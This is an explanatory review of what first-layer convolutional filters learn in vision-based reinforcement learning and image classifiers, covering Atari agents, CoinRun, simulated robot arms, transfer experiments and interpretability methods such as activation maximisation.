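# What First-Layer Convolutional Filters Learn in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning, and Whether They Are Task-General

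## What a first-layer filter is, and what it would mean for it to be task-general

Vision-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error to act from images. The program receives a camera picture or a video-game screen, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures success. The part that turns images into actions is called the policy, and it is often a convolutional neural network. The first layer of such a network consists of small grids of learned weights, called first-layer filters, which the network applies to every patch of the image. Later layers receive visual information only through these filters, so they can't recover anything the filters discard.

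When researchers display the filters, they often find detectors of edges, of contrasts between colours, or of patches in the colour of the object that a robot must reach. Networks that label photographs develop similar filters, which has encouraged the view that first-layer filters are general-purpose and that almost any visual task could share them. It is less clear whether this holds for filters learned from reward, because most of the direct evidence dates from 2014 to 2023 and comes from small networks, and researchers have used "general" to make several different claims.

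### Learning from pixels and reward

A visuomotor policy turns camera images, sometimes with joint readings, into robot movements. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained an early example on a real PR2 research robot, which learned to screw a cap onto a bottle and hang a coat hanger on a rack. Three convolutional layers processed the image, the robot's joint readings (proprioception) entered after these layers, and three more layers computed the motor torques. The network learned to reproduce good movements that a simpler learning method had already found.

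Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies much less guidance. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, had two simulated robot arms, the Fetch and the Jaco, reach for a red target. The only reward was a single point for coming within 10 cm of it. At each time step *t*, a policy with weights θ gives every available action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*; θ), where *s* stands for the current input. Training adjusts θ to make the expected return as large as possible:

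$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

In this formula *r* is the reward, *T* is the length of the attempt, and γ is a discount that makes early rewards count for more. Dai and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an arm that reaches the target with its tenth action earns 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, while an arm that needs sixty actions earns about 0.55. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the return after each action with the return the network predicted. In small steps, it makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and those that did worse less likely.

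The only signal that changes a first-layer filter's weights starts at the action probabilities and the predicted return and travels backwards through every other layer. Training does not specify that the filter should detect edges or the color red.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A colour photograph consists of three channels, planes of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. Suppose that these numbers run from 0 to 1. A filter has one weight for each position in its grid and each channel. The layer places the grid on a patch of the image, multiplies every weight by the number underneath it, adds the products together across all positions and channels, and adds a constant, the bias. It then moves the grid along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats the sum with the same weights. Finally a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces any negative total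 with zero. For filter *k*, at row *i* and column *j* of the output, with stride *s*:

$$y_k(i,j)=\max\left(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_k(c,u,v)\;x(c,\;si+u,\;sj+v)\right)$$

The sums run over the channels *c* and over the rows *u* and columns *v* of the grid. The symbols *w*, *b* and *x* stand for the weights, the bias and the image.

The table compares two filters that are small enough to work through by hand, since each covers one pixel and has a bias of zero. The red-only filter has weights (1, 0, 0) for red, green and blue. The colour-opponent filter has weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), so red excites it and green and blue inhibit it.

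| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Red-only filter | Colour-opponent filter, before ReLU | Colour-opponent filter, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The red-only filter responds equally to a red ball, a yellow ball and a white wall. That may be good enough in a simulator where only the target contains much red. The opponent filter ignores the wall and responds half as strongly to the yellow ball as to the red one. However, it also gives 0.5 for a red pixel at half brightness, (0.5, 0, 0), so it cannot distinguish dim red from bright yellow. A later layer can tell them apart by combining the two filters, because dim red gives 0.5 on both, whereas yellow gives 1 on the red-only filter and 0.5 on the opponent filter.

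An edge detector needs at least two columns of weights, such as −1 on the left and +1 on the right for a greyscale image. This filter outputs 0.7 where brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.9 between the columns, and 0 on an evenly lit surface. Where brightness falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the sum is −0.7 and the ReLU turns it into 0, so a network also needs a mirror-image filter to detect both sides of a bright object. A wider filter, with repeated stripes of negative and positive weights that fade towards the borders, is Gabor-like.

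The edges a filter can detect depend on which colour channels it weights. Where a white table meets a red ball, the red channel is 1 on both sides, so an edge detector on that channel outputs zero. The green and blue channels drop from 1 to 0, so a filter needs weights on at least one of them to detect the red ball's border.

The formula also shows how training changes a filter. To update a weight, training multiplies the pixel value under it by an error signal from the later layers, at every position where the filter was active, and sums the results. Under plain gradient descent, a trained filter therefore equals its random starting values plus a weighted sum of image patches from training. We would expect it to contain traces of the training scene, including the target's colour, and also edges, since almost any scene has many of them.

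### Two common first layers

Much research on game-playing agents uses the network that Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari video games in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives its dimensions. The input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels with a stride of 4. Each filter therefore has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights and is applied at 20 × 20 positions on the screen. Bista's 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still teaches an Atari-style network with the same first layer.

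The four input channels of this network are greyscale frames from different times. A filter with −1 on an older frame and +1 on the newest responds wherever the image has just become brighter, which makes it a crude motion detector. The network cannot learn a colour-opponent filter, because a red and a green of equal brightness have the same value after conversion to greyscale. The absence of colour filters in these Atari agents is therefore due to their input, and it leaves open whether reward would produce such filters in a network trained on colour images.

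In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained a Jaco robot arm on 64 by 64 pixel colour images. Their first layer used 8 by 8 filters with a stride of 4. The network trained in simulation had 16 of these filters, and the smaller networks trained on the physical arm had 8. Each filter has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 weights and is applied at 15 × 15 positions. With their biases, the 16 filters contain 3,088 parameters, about one per cent of the 299,000 in the version of the network with a memory, on which Dai and colleagues based theirs. Each filter spans an eighth of the image's width, so a small target can fit largely inside a single patch, and a first-layer filter can come close to being a detector of the target itself.

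### Resemblance, reuse and advantage

Levine and colleagues relied on a mild form of the idea that early vision is independent of the task. Before training their policy, they trained its convolutional layers to predict things like object positions, on the intuition that low-level vision can be learned before control. The stronger claim, that first-layer filters are general across tasks, goes back to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They observed that networks trained on natural images almost always learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in the first layer, whatever the dataset and training objective, and called these features general for that reason. They then defined generality as the extent to which features from a task A can be used for another task B. The claim that similar filters appear across tasks is separate from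 the claim that filters from one task can be used for another, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

The original observation was *resemblance*, meaning that networks trained separately on different tasks develop similar filters. Researchers can check for it by displaying the filters side by side or measuring their structure.

The formal definition concerns *reuse*, which has to be tested by experiment. The experimenter copies the filters from a network trained on task A into a new network, gives the other layers random weights, and trains the new network on task B. The copied weights can be kept fixed during this training (freezing) or allowed to change (fine-tuning). Freezing is the clearer test, because fine-tuning may change the filters so much that a good score no longer shows that the originals were useful. But neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training,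 and new upper layers cannot always relearn that fit when the filters are frozen. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added a control in which they froze layers from a network trained on B itself and retrained the rest on B. In their image classifiers, freezing the first layer caused almost no loss of performance in either the transfer test or the control.

A successful reuse test doesn't show how well the new network would have done without the borrowed filters. Filters from A have an *advantage* on B if they lead to a higher final score or shorter training time than random filters do, or than filters trained on B from scratch. Reused weights can also make a network learn a new task worse than it would from scratch, which is known as negative transfer.

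Random filters are a stronger baseline than one might expect. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five agents learned the Atari game Pong with convolutional layers frozen at their random starting weights, and all five reached expert play. However, Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports that they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an even score against the opponent. If those frozen filters had come from another game, the final scores alone would have looked like evidence of successful reuse.

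Filters from one task can resemble most of those learned on another and still not be reusable there, because they may miss information the new task needs. For example, task A might produce good edge detectors that weight red, green and blue equally, and these may match most of the filters from task B. But if B requires the policy to choose a red ball over a blue one of the same brightness, task A's filters give identical outputs for both balls, and training the later layers cannot recover the difference.

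Two trained networks may both learn clean edge detectors and still gain little from exchanging them, because many different sets of filters, including some random ones, keep enough information for later layers to build what they need. For example, suppose a first layer contains three one-pixel filters, for red, green and blue. The next layer can weight their outputs by 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to produce the colour-opponent detector from the table, even though the first layer has no such filter.

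All three claims differ from *robustness*, which is how well one policy still performs one task when the scene changes. Dai and colleagues tested it by adding a ball of another colour, dimming the light, making the table reflective or moving the camera, with no further training. The usual way to improve robustness is domain randomisation, which means training in simulation while colours, textures or other properties change at random. In their version, the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and background changed at every time step, and only the target kept its appearance. A policy trained this way might work with any tablecloth and yet depend on filters for red that would be useless with a green target. Conversely, a policy may fail under a new lamp because of its later layers, even though its edge filters would work for another task.

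### When the encoder comes from elsewhere

Many current robot policies start with an encoder, the image-processing part of the network, already trained on other images, rather than learning their filters from reward. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, describe models built on pretrained vision-language networks as the dominant approach to multi-task manipulation. Norton calls freezing pretrained encoders common in robot learning, whereas Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, consider fine-tuning them more typical.

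Some of these encoders are still convolutional, but most of those compared in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) are vision transformers. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this step, called patch embedding, is a single convolution whose filter size and stride both equal the width of a patch. The counterpart of a first-layer filter is therefore one grid of weights in the patch embedding. The encoder that Chen and colleagues use has patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 588 weights per filter on a colour image. The patches do not overlap, and no ReLU directly follows the sum, so negative totals are kept. Even so, *LeViT* (2021) reports patterns similar to Gabor filters at the input of a trained vision transformer.

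Pretraining does not always help either. Chen and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised encoders on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Pretraining raised a transformer's score from 78.1 to 97.0 per cent but lowered a convolutional encoder's from 82.1 to 74.5 per cent. However, these policies learned from demonstrations, and the comparison covers whole encoders, of which the first layer is a small part.

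## Filters seen directly in image classifiers and game-playing agents

Researchers expect a first layer to contain edge and colour detectors because they found them in networks that label photographs. By 2014, according to Yosinski and colleagues, this was so expected that anything else in a network trained on natural images made researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. These networks had different training objectives, but unlike an Atari agent, they all learned from photographs and none had to choose actions.

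### Transplanting layers between classifiers

To test whether a second task could use such filters, Yosinski and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves of 500, A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on each half, then ran the reuse test and the same-task control described in the previous section, copying the first layer, the first two layers, and so on up to the first seven. They tried both freezing and fine-tuning the copied layers each time. Training one network took about nine and a half days on the hardware of the time, so the average for each layer comes from few networks.

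A network trained from scratch on task B labelled 62.5 per cent of its validation photographs correctly. Freezing two layers from task A lowered accuracy almost as little as freezing one. The loss was slight with three layers, grew from the fourth layer on, and reached about 8 percentage points with seven. Part of that loss arose because the new layers fitted the frozen ones poorly, rather than because the task changed. Even when the frozen layers came from B, accuracy fell if the freezing stopped in the middle of the network, most of all at the fourth or fifth layer.

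Random halves of ImageNet are very similar tasks, though. ImageNet has 13 categories of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, so each half gets six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 551 categories of man-made things in one set and 449 categories of natural things in the other. This time the accuracy loss grew faster with each additional frozen layer and reached about 25 points.

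They also found an advantage. Networks that started with layers from A and then fine-tuned them ended up 1.6 points more accurate, on average, than networks trained on B from scratch, and copying a single layer was enough to bring some gain. Longer training does not explain this, because the fine-tuned controls trained for just as long without improving as much. Frozen random filters did badly: accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. (Earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters nearly as good as learned ones, and Yosinski and colleagues allowed that other settings might have helped theirs.)

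That is good evidence that the first layer was general in all three senses: resemblance, reuse and advantage. But both tasks involved naming objects in photographs, and Yosinski and colleagues noted that generality, by their definition, depends on how similar the two tasks are. Whether the generality should extend to a robot or a game depends on why the filters take this form.

### Why photographs produce edges and opposed colours

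Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness. Where they differ, the change tends to run along a line, because objects have outlines. In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed that this regularity is enough to produce filters that look like edge detectors. Their method, sparse coding, describes each image patch *x* as a sum of components φ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*, and looks for components that allow an accurate description with few large coefficients. A common form of the objective is:

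$$\min_{\phi,\,a}\;\left\|x-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The left-hand term measures the error of the description, the right-hand term penalises the coefficients, and λ sets the balance between them. Describing an 8 by 8 patch that is black on the left half and white on the right takes 32 non-zero coefficients if each component is a single pixel, but only one if a component already has the shape of this edge. Since photographs contain edges at every angle, the set of components that minimises the two terms together over a large collection of patches includes edges at many angles.

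*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) traces this line of work further. In 1997, Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters by searching for components that were as statistically independent as possible. In 2015, Wang and colleagues applied a related method to natural colour images and obtained edges that contrast dark with light, yellow with blue, and red with green. These methods use no labels or reward, so the images must account for much of what a first layer learns.

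Deep classifiers provide a more direct check, because a researcher can scramble the labels without changing the photographs. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, did this with an eleven-layer network that has eight convolutional layers. They treated each 7 by 7 grid of weights as a list of 49 numbers and computed, for every layer, the patterns along which these lists vary most (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). The same few patterns dominated every layer from the second on. They also appeared with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids, with three different collections of photographs, and, slightly distorted, when every photograph had a random label and the network could only memorise.

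The first layer was the exception in Guth and Ménard's study. Its patterns differed from the shared set, and they showed them separately, so the study does not prove that first layers are universal. They relied on earlier work for the claim that first layers contain Gabor-like filters.

They also compared how networks combine channels, by fixing the spatial patterns in every layer to five of the shared ones and their negatives and training only the weights that mix the channels. The mixtures were similar across collections, including two sets of 100 ImageNet categories with no category in common, though the similarity was weaker in layers closer to the output. Between networks trained on true and random labels, the similarity was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is roughly the most that sampling noise allows. So what a classifier has to predict has little effect on the spatial shapes of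 its filters, but considerably affects how it combines channels. In the first layer the channels are colours, so one would expect the task to affect those filters mainly in how they combine colours.

Harris and colleagues' own experiments support this. They trained 2,490 small networks under nine sets of conditions, most of them to classify images, and borrowed a test from the physiology of vision. The baseline is a filter's response to a black image. A filter is colour-opponent if some colours raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below. The opponent filter from the previous section, with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), passes if its bias is 0.5, because its response is then 0.5 to black, 1.5 to red and 0 to blue. They tested filters for edge detection in the same way, using gratings of black and white stripes.

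Harris and colleagues varied the number of filters in the second convolutional layer from 1 to 32. When this layer was narrow, almost all its filters became opponent to both colours and stripes, and most filters in the next layer were not opponent at all. Wide networks did not show this split between layers. A first layer without colour-opponent filters is therefore no evidence that the network ignores colour differences.

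Several controls then separated the influence of the data from that of the architecture:

- Networks with their initial random weights never had opponent filters, so training produces them.
- Networks that learned to read house numbers, where colour hardly matters, had plenty of filters opponent to stripes but few opponent to colours. The largest still read more than 90 per cent of the digits correctly.
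- When Harris and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the images at random, most colour opponency disappeared and the opponency to stripes remained.
- When they rotated every hue by 90 degrees, a group of filters that had responded most to orange-red responded most to green instead, which is a shift of exactly 90 degrees.

Colour filters match the colours that occur in the training images and appear when those colours help with the task. This supports the expectation that a policy trained to find a red ball will develop filters for red. Edge filters depend much less on the training images and the task.

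The most detailed recent description of a first layer also concerns classifiers. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of a standard 34-layer network into three types: smooth filters of a single colour that span the whole grid, filters split between two nearly complementary colours, and Gabor-like edge detectors. The types were clearest in a network trained on ImageNet's ordinary colour photographs to reproduce the outputs of another network, which had been trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it captures moving outlines but no colour.

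The filters of this second network were much smoother than those of an ordinary classifier. The correlation between neighbouring weights was 0.575, compared with 0.391 in the ordinary classifier, and the correlation between the weights for different colour channels was 0.747, compared with 0.549. The ordinary classifier's filters looked noisy by comparison, which casts doubt on the belief that noise in a first layer means a bug. The smoother network classified only 53.5 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 73.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Its weak teacher probably explains most of that gap, but the result is still a reason not to judge a first layer by its appearance. The smoother network was also trained without the strong image distortions used for the ordinary one. Kihara and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the smoothness, though they did not train a network to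 separate the two effects.

They also compared each first-layer filter in one network with the most similar filter in another, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, and averaged the results. Every pair of networks scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Filters of this size with independent random weights would score about 0.2, but smooth filters resemble each other more by chance, so the scores are closer to chance than that figure suggests. Still, the networks' first-layer filters were much more similar than the filters in the next block of layers, where the scores ranged from 0.135 to 0.161.

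### First layers in the Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest look at filters learned from reward. It collected agents trained on 55 Atari games with seven algorithms. All seven used the Atari network described in the previous section, with its 8 by 8 filters and four greyscale input frames, so differences between the filters cannot come from the design of the convolutional layers.

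Five of the seven algorithms send an error signal backwards through the network. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn to predict the return of each action, while A2C and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The other two algorithms are evolutionary and change all the weights at random, favouring changes that led to higher scores without calculating how any single weight contributed. Such and colleagues took finished DQN and Rainbow agents from an earlier release and trained agents with the other five algorithms themselves, using at least three random starts for each.

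Edge detectors appeared only sometimes in the agents trained with gradients, and they never seemed as crisp as those in image classifiers. Such et al. suggested that this may be because Atari screens lack the visual complexity of natural images. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since a game like Pong consists of a few rectangles on a plain background.

Within the collection, every gradient-based algorithm produced filters with visible spatial structure in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. In Venture, DQN and A2C often failed to learn to play, and the filters from those failed runs consistently looked much more random. Successful learning therefore adds structure to these filters that the network's architecture alone does not guarantee. This fits the way gradient descent builds filters out of image patches, since an agent that rarely receives a reward gets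 little error signal to build them with.

More surprisingly, the evolutionary agents' filters were irregular even in games where they scored competitively with the gradient-based agents. The update rule may again explain this. The genetic algorithm in the Zoo created 1,000 networks in each generation by adding a small random number to every weight, and bred the next generation from the best 20. These random numbers are independent, so nothing pushes neighbouring weights towards similar values unless smoothness raises the score. Gradient updates, by contrast, consist of image patches, in which neighbouring pixels are already similar. If this explanation is right, some of the regularity of learned filters comes from the training method and does not affect how well the agent plays. The competitive evolutionary agents show that an agent can play some Atari games well without neat edge detectors,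 and the random encoders that learned Pong also suggest this.

Such and colleagues also measured how strongly the filters weight each of the four frames. In the gradient-based agents (Ape-X, Rainbow, DQN and A2C), the weights were larger on the newest frame than on earlier ones. The evolutionary agents did not show this pattern. One of the two evolutionary algorithms also penalises large weights, so a weight penalty alone cannot explain the difference. Such and colleagues proposed that gradient-based agents weight the newest frame more because present observations influence the error signal more than past ones.

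The ratio of past to present weights also varied between games, and for such a crude measure it agreed impressively well with the results of a much more elaborate method. In 2016 Dann and colleagues had used that method, which is based on information theory, to identify eight games in which DQN's actions depend on memory. Among the games that both studies covered, three of the four with the highest ratios were on that list, as were six of the top twelve.

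Many filters repeated roughly the same spatial pattern in all four frames, fainter in the older ones. A filter of this kind responds most to things that stay in place, so it is not a motion detector, even though it covers several frames. Suppose its pattern is the simple edge detector from the previous section, with strengths of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 from the oldest frame to the newest. An edge of contrast 0.7 that stays in place for all four frames produces a response of 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96, while the same edge produces only 0.7 if it has just appeared.

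Such and colleagues examined what filters detect by recording where on the screen each filter responded most strongly during play and cutting out those patches. At least one filter responded to change: in a Rainbow agent that played Seaquest, the patches for one first-layer filter showed blinking objects. The submarine can blink when its oxygen is about to run out, and the oxygen meter blinks when it is low, so this filter detects a cue that matters for survival in the game. Another filter in the same agent always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen. Such and colleagues think it may provide a reference point that later filters use to locate other things. They also found first-layer filters that detect the edges of the screen.

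Calling these filters "edge detectors" can be misleading. A filter that responds to the border of the screen does detect an edge, and it might not stand out among filters from an image classifier. But it may be useful to this agent only because the border never moves, and a camera on a robot arm would not provide a fixed border.

Such and colleagues also used activation maximisation, starting from random noise and adjusting four artificial frames by gradient steps until a chosen filter responded as strongly as possible. For first-layer filters of DQN and Rainbow in Seaquest, the results again looked like edge detectors. In the first layer, however, this check is hardly independent of looking at the weights. The response before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so if pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the image that maximises it is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative,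 which makes it a high-contrast version of the filter. The method becomes informative in later layers, where there is no simple way to display the weights.

### Does varied training make filters easier to interpret?

The suggestion that Atari screens are too plain for crisp edge detectors is an instance of the diversity hypothesis, which Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Understanding RL Vision*. The hypothesis is that a network tends to develop features people can interpret at a given level of abstraction, such as local patterns or whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They reasoned that a network does not need general features if it can memorise a few particular cases, and that features which only recognise memorised cases make little sense to people. They held the converse, that varied data lead to interpretable features, less strictly,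 because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

The hypothesis came from an agent that played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program builds each level at random from a small stock of pictures. The agent saw one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, and its first layer had 16 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Because its input was in colour, it could have learned colour-opponent filters, unlike the Atari agents.

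Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features in the third of a game-playing network's five convolutional layers, where they could identify detectors for coins, enemies and circular saws. The game also varies at the level of objects, because it rearranges them. The low-level features were much harder to interpret and seemed to be mostly memorised configurations of colours, sufficient to pick out the game's few visual patterns. The network learned from reward and had colour available, but it did not obviously develop the orderly set of edge and opposed-colour filters that training on photographs produces.

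To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each agent were interpretable, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows their average results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
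| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the measurements are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the displays, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". A larger problem for this report is that the ratings concern object features in the third layer. Changing the number of levels changes how objects are arranged but not the images used to draw them, so the experiment hardly varied the image patches that first-layer filters process.

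To vary what the agent saw, they retrained it on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures, and separately added noise to the images. They hoped activation maximisation would then give recognisable pictures in the deeper layers, but it still produced clouds of colour. They attributed this to CoinRun demanding so little visual skill that an agent can still get by with small, informative groups of pixels. They concluded that the hypothesis may need refining, and that diversity may matter only in relation to what the task requires.

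The blurry edge detectors in the Atari Zoo fit the hypothesis, since each game shows much the same screens over and over. But Atari differs from photographs in many other ways, including the lack of colour and the kind of task, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity.

Other Atari results fit the hypothesis less well. The Seaquest filters for blinking objects and for a fixed place on the screen are easy to interpret, even though the game's scenery barely changes. People can interpret them because they match peculiarities of the game, which goes against the premise that only general features make sense to people. A fair reply is that the hypothesis describes a tendency and that two filters are only anecdotal evidence.

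The evolutionary agents played the same games as the gradient-based agents but developed less regular filters, so the training method can matter as much as the game. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's behaviour determines which screens it sees. In Seaquest, however, A2C and both evolutionary algorithms settled into the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out. A2C must therefore have seen similar screens to the evolutionary agents, yet it still learned structured filters, which strengthens the evidence that the training method matters.

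No later study appears to have systematically varied the look of a game and then examined the first layer, but classifiers provide indirect evidence about the idea. Shuffling the colours in Harris and colleagues' experiment made the training images more varied in colour, yet colour-opponent filters became rarer because colour no longer indicated the category. This supports Hilton and colleagues' refinement that the variety has to be useful for the task. Kihara and colleagues' two networks were trained on the same photographs and developed filters of very different smoothness. The diversity of the images therefore cannot explain the difference, although the networks' targets and the image distortions could.

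Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined the link between generality and interpretability at the other end of the network, just before the output. They broke down what each of 162 vision models represents there into 50 components, and asked people to label a sample. People found 78 per cent of the components that rarely recurred in other models uninterpretable, compared with only 4 per cent of those that recurred most. This fits the premise that general features are the ones people can interpret. However, differences in training data did not explain which components recurred, and most of these models had learned from large and varied collections of photographs, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when training data lacks variety.

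### What the weights leave open

Unlike most parts of a neural network, a first-layer filter has weights and a bias that describe it completely. Anyone who has them can calculate the filter's response to any image and show, for example, that it treats red and green alike, ignores older frames, or cannot respond to an evenly lit surface. No amount of testing on example images could establish these properties as firmly.

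Published pictures of filters are less reliable than the weights themselves. Kihara and colleagues, for instance, rescaled each displayed filter so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest became 1. This is a sensible way to make patterns visible, but a filter with weights between −0.001 and 0.001 then looks as bold as one with weights between −1 and 1. The absolute size of the weights is not a safe guide to a filter's importance either. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by ten also multiplies its ReLU output by ten, so dividing the next layer's weights on that output by ten leaves the network's final output unchanged. This rescaling does not affect comparisons within a filter, such as the ratio between its weights on old and new frames.

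Papers that show pictures of filters also rarely report how many there are of each type. Such and colleagues showed representative examples and wrote that edge detectors "sometimes" arise, but they did not say what qualifies as an edge detector or how many filters met that standard. Readers therefore cannot tell whether edge detectors make up a tenth of the first layer or half of it, or whether DQN has more of them than A2C.

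A filter that is easy to interpret may still have little effect. Its bias may be so negative that the ReLU outputs zero for every image the agent meets, or the next layer may give its output almost no weight. A visible detector may also account for only part of what an agent detects, as Hilton and colleagues found with a third-layer feature that responded to the circular saws in CoinRun. When they edited the following layer so that it could no longer receive this feature, the share of levels that the agent failed because of a saw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures from other causes barely changed. The agent was therefore using the feature to avoid saws. But when they left the agent intact and made the saws invisible, it failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them. The edited agent was evidently still detecting many of the saws by some other route, which the display of features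 had not revealed.

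## Filters of two simulated robot arms: preferred images and spatial structure

In CoinRun, adding levels rearranged the objects but hardly changed the image patches that reach the first layer. Dai and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on one task, either in a scene that always looked the same or in one where the patches varied because surfaces kept changing colour and texture, and then compared the filters. The policies received colour images, so their filters, unlike those of the Atari agents, could become selective for the target's colour.

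The first version of the study dates from 2019. A later revision replaced parts of the filter analysis, and Dai and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Neurocomputing* in July 2022.

### Two arms and eight training conditions

The target was a red ball. For each robot, Dai and colleagues trained networks with and without domain randomisation, and with and without proprioception. They trained five networks from random starts in each of these eight conditions, giving 40 networks, 20 of them trained with randomisation. At every time step, each network received one 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Networks without proprioception had to find both the ball and the arm in that image.

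| | Fetch | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | Gripper position, up to 5 cm along each of three axes per step | Speed of six joints, up to 0.6 radians per second |
| Settings for each axis or joint | 5 | 5 |
| Possible combined actions | 125 | 15,625 |
| Where the ball can appear | A 21 by 31 cm area of the table | A 40 by 40 by 40 cm volume beside the base |
| Proprioceptive readings | 30 | 18 |
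| Ball positions in the test | 80 | 250 |

The Jaco's task is much harder. Its policy has to coordinate six joints, while the Fetch policy only chooses where the gripper should go. The Jaco's uniform appearance also makes its pose harder to see, and its ball can be at any height.

The size of the target area also matters, because an attempt succeeds as soon as the arm comes within 10 cm of the ball's centre. A Fetch gripper at ball height in the middle of the target area would be within 10 cm of 48 per cent of the possible ball positions (a circle of 314 cm² within an area of 651 cm²). For the Jaco, the corresponding share of the target volume is 6.5 per cent. A Fetch policy can therefore succeed with a rough estimate of the ball's position, and its filters need not be very precise.

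The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, keeps each change to the policy small by maximising:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

Here ρ is the new probability of the action taken divided by its old probability, and *A*, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the network had predicted. With ε set to 0.1, once the probability of an action that turned out better than predicted rises from 0.20 to above 0.22, this term sends no error signal for that action back to the filters until the algorithm has collected new experience. Two other terms train the network to predict the return and discourage it from settling on one action too early.

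Each round of training used 128 time steps from each of 32 copies of the simulator. In up to 5,000 rounds, a network could train on about 20 million steps, or five weeks of robot time at 6.67 decisions per second. This training took one day on a single graphics card.

Almost every network mastered the conditions it trained under. However, the Jaco networks trained with randomisation and without proprioception reached only 65 per cent of targets in the simulator's ordinary scene, which was not part of their training. The other seven groups reached at least 98 per cent. Apart from that one group, differences between the filters therefore reflect different ways of doing the task well, rather than differences in success.

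### Building a preferred image

In the basic form of activation maximisation, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defines it, one repeatedly moves the image *x* a small step in the direction that most increases the activation *a* of a chosen unit:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Without further restrictions, the result is often fine speckle that excites the unit and looks like nothing in the training images. Dai and colleagues tried several remedies and settled on the following procedure:

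1. Fill a three-channel image with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Enlarge or shrink the image by a small random amount.
3. Shift it by a small random amount (jitter).
4. Blur it slightly.
5. Compute the filter's output at every position and take the average.
6. Calculate how each pixel value affects this average, divide the resulting gradient by its length, and add 0.1 times the result to the image.
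7. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
8. Return to step 2, for 20 iterations in all.

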